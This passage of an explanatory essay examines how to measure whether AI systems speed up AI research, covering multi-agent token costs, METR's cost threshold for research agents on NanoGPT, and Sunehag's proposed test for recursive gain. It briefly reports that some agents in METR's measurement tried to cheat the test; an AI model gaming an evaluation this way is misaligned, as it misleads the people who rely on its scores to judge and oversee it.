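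Some evidence shows how much effort is lost when many agents work together. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) describes Ord's analysis of groups of OpenAI's agents on SEC-Bench Pro, a computer-security test. To reach the same score as one agent, four agents needed about twice as many tokens (short pieces of text) in total, and 16 agents needed about four times as many. If every agent writes at the same speed, four agents finish in about half the time one agent takes, and 16 finish in about a quarter.

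Speed on this test therefore rises roughly as the square root of the number of agents, which corresponds to a λ of 0.5 in the economists' equation for ideas. Because r equals λ divided by β, r is half what it would be if λ were 1. That could easily turn accelerating progress into slowing progress, but it wouldn't create a ceiling. The evidence comes from a single test, and research projects may be easier or harder to divide up than the test was.

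METR has also directly measured the level of spending at which AI agents doing research become more expensive than people, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. For individual models, that level was a few thousand dollars at most on NanoGPT, a small language model that people have worked to train faster. People had put in an estimated $250,000 worth of effort, and the agents had contributed very little to overall progress. The agents mostly adjusted settings, and some tried to cheat the test.

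This is good evidence that the gains from these agents shrank quickly on one well-studied problem. But the newest models METR tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and several stronger generations have followed. Easy gains are also harder to find in a project that people have already improved many times. Repeating the measurement with each new model would show whether the limit is rising, which matters more for the loop than how high the limit is for any one model.

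### Sunehag's test for recursive gain

Sunehag of Google DeepMind proposed a more direct test in October 2026. It measures how much work a new system needs to achieve a further improvement, rather than how good the system is.

Sunehag sets two conditions for "positive recursive gain". First, a system must have helped produce its successor, so that changing something in the system would have changed how the successor came about. Second, the successor must be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work than the first system needed, or a larger one with the same work. Sunehag counts improvement as recursive only if this happens over several generations, with the same evaluator and the same rules for counting work.

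Suppose system A needs 1,000 units of work to produce B, which is 10% better than A. B passes if it can produce a system 10% better than itself with 800 units, but fails if it needs 1,250, even if it works twice as fast as A and finishes sooner. The target has to rise with each generation because B could probably rebuild a system of its own quality with very little work, and that wouldn't show that the next improvement had become easier.

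The test agrees with r in Eth and Davidson's illustration when it is applied to computation. The chips are fixed, so the computation used for each doubling is proportional to the time it takes. Each system passes if the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and fails if they take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If r is constant, systems therefore pass exactly when r is above 1. A failure implies that progress is slowing on this measure, but the total can still grow without limit.

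If work comes in whole steps and an improvement of a given size first takes 1,000 steps, that number can fall at most 999 times before it reaches one. Capability could still keep growing after that. For example, a system that became 10% better with every step would grow exponentially.

Sunehag counts human and machine work separately because one can fall while the other rises. Suppose A's improvement took 100 hours of human work and 1,000 units of computation, while B's takes 20 hours and 3,000 units. If people can supply 10 hours a day and machines 500 units, and both can work at the same time, A's improvement takes ten days and B's takes six. B's improvement is faster and needs less human work, but B fails on computation because it needs three times as much. Much of the disagreement about whether AI research is becoming more productive could come from counting only human work or only computation.

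The test still requires choosing a scale, because someone has to decide which improvements are comparable. Sunehag also defines the test by the minimum work needed, but a laboratory observes only the work it actually used, so a wasteful project could make a good system fail the test.

### What a laboratory would have to publish

To apply the test, a laboratory would have to score every generation, including unreleased models, on a fixed set of tasks hard enough to leave plenty of room for higher scores. It would also need to publish the measurement errors, because a successor that seems to need 5% less work may not differ from its producer.

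The next step is to count the inputs to each generation: hours of human work, and computation divided between training, experiments and running AI researchers. The count should include failed projects and outside help. Sunehag notes that laboratories buy training tasks from companies such as Scale AI and train on code that other people publish. If a new model improves with less work and computation from the laboratory because somebody else has prepared better training material, the laboratory's own records would overstate the model's productivity.

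Records alone can't separate the effect of a better AI system from that of other changes between generations. A laboratory could run a matched trial to separate them. It would give the producer and the successor the same code, data and tools, ask each to improve on itself by a comparable amount, and repeat this many times to find the budget at which each usually succeeds. A further run without the producer's help would show whether the producer had contributed to the successor. Full-scale training runs would be too expensive to repeat this many times, so the trial would probably have to use smaller models.

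One such comparison would tell us whether the latest improvement became easier. Estimating a ceiling would require results for many generations.

Some of the data already exist. METR saw figures on Anthropic's training compute, internal test scores and estimates of the speed-up from AI. But Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models, which a matched trial would need. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. A laboratory worried about this could publish only the ratio of the successor's work to its producer's, which would reveal much less about its methods than the underlying records.
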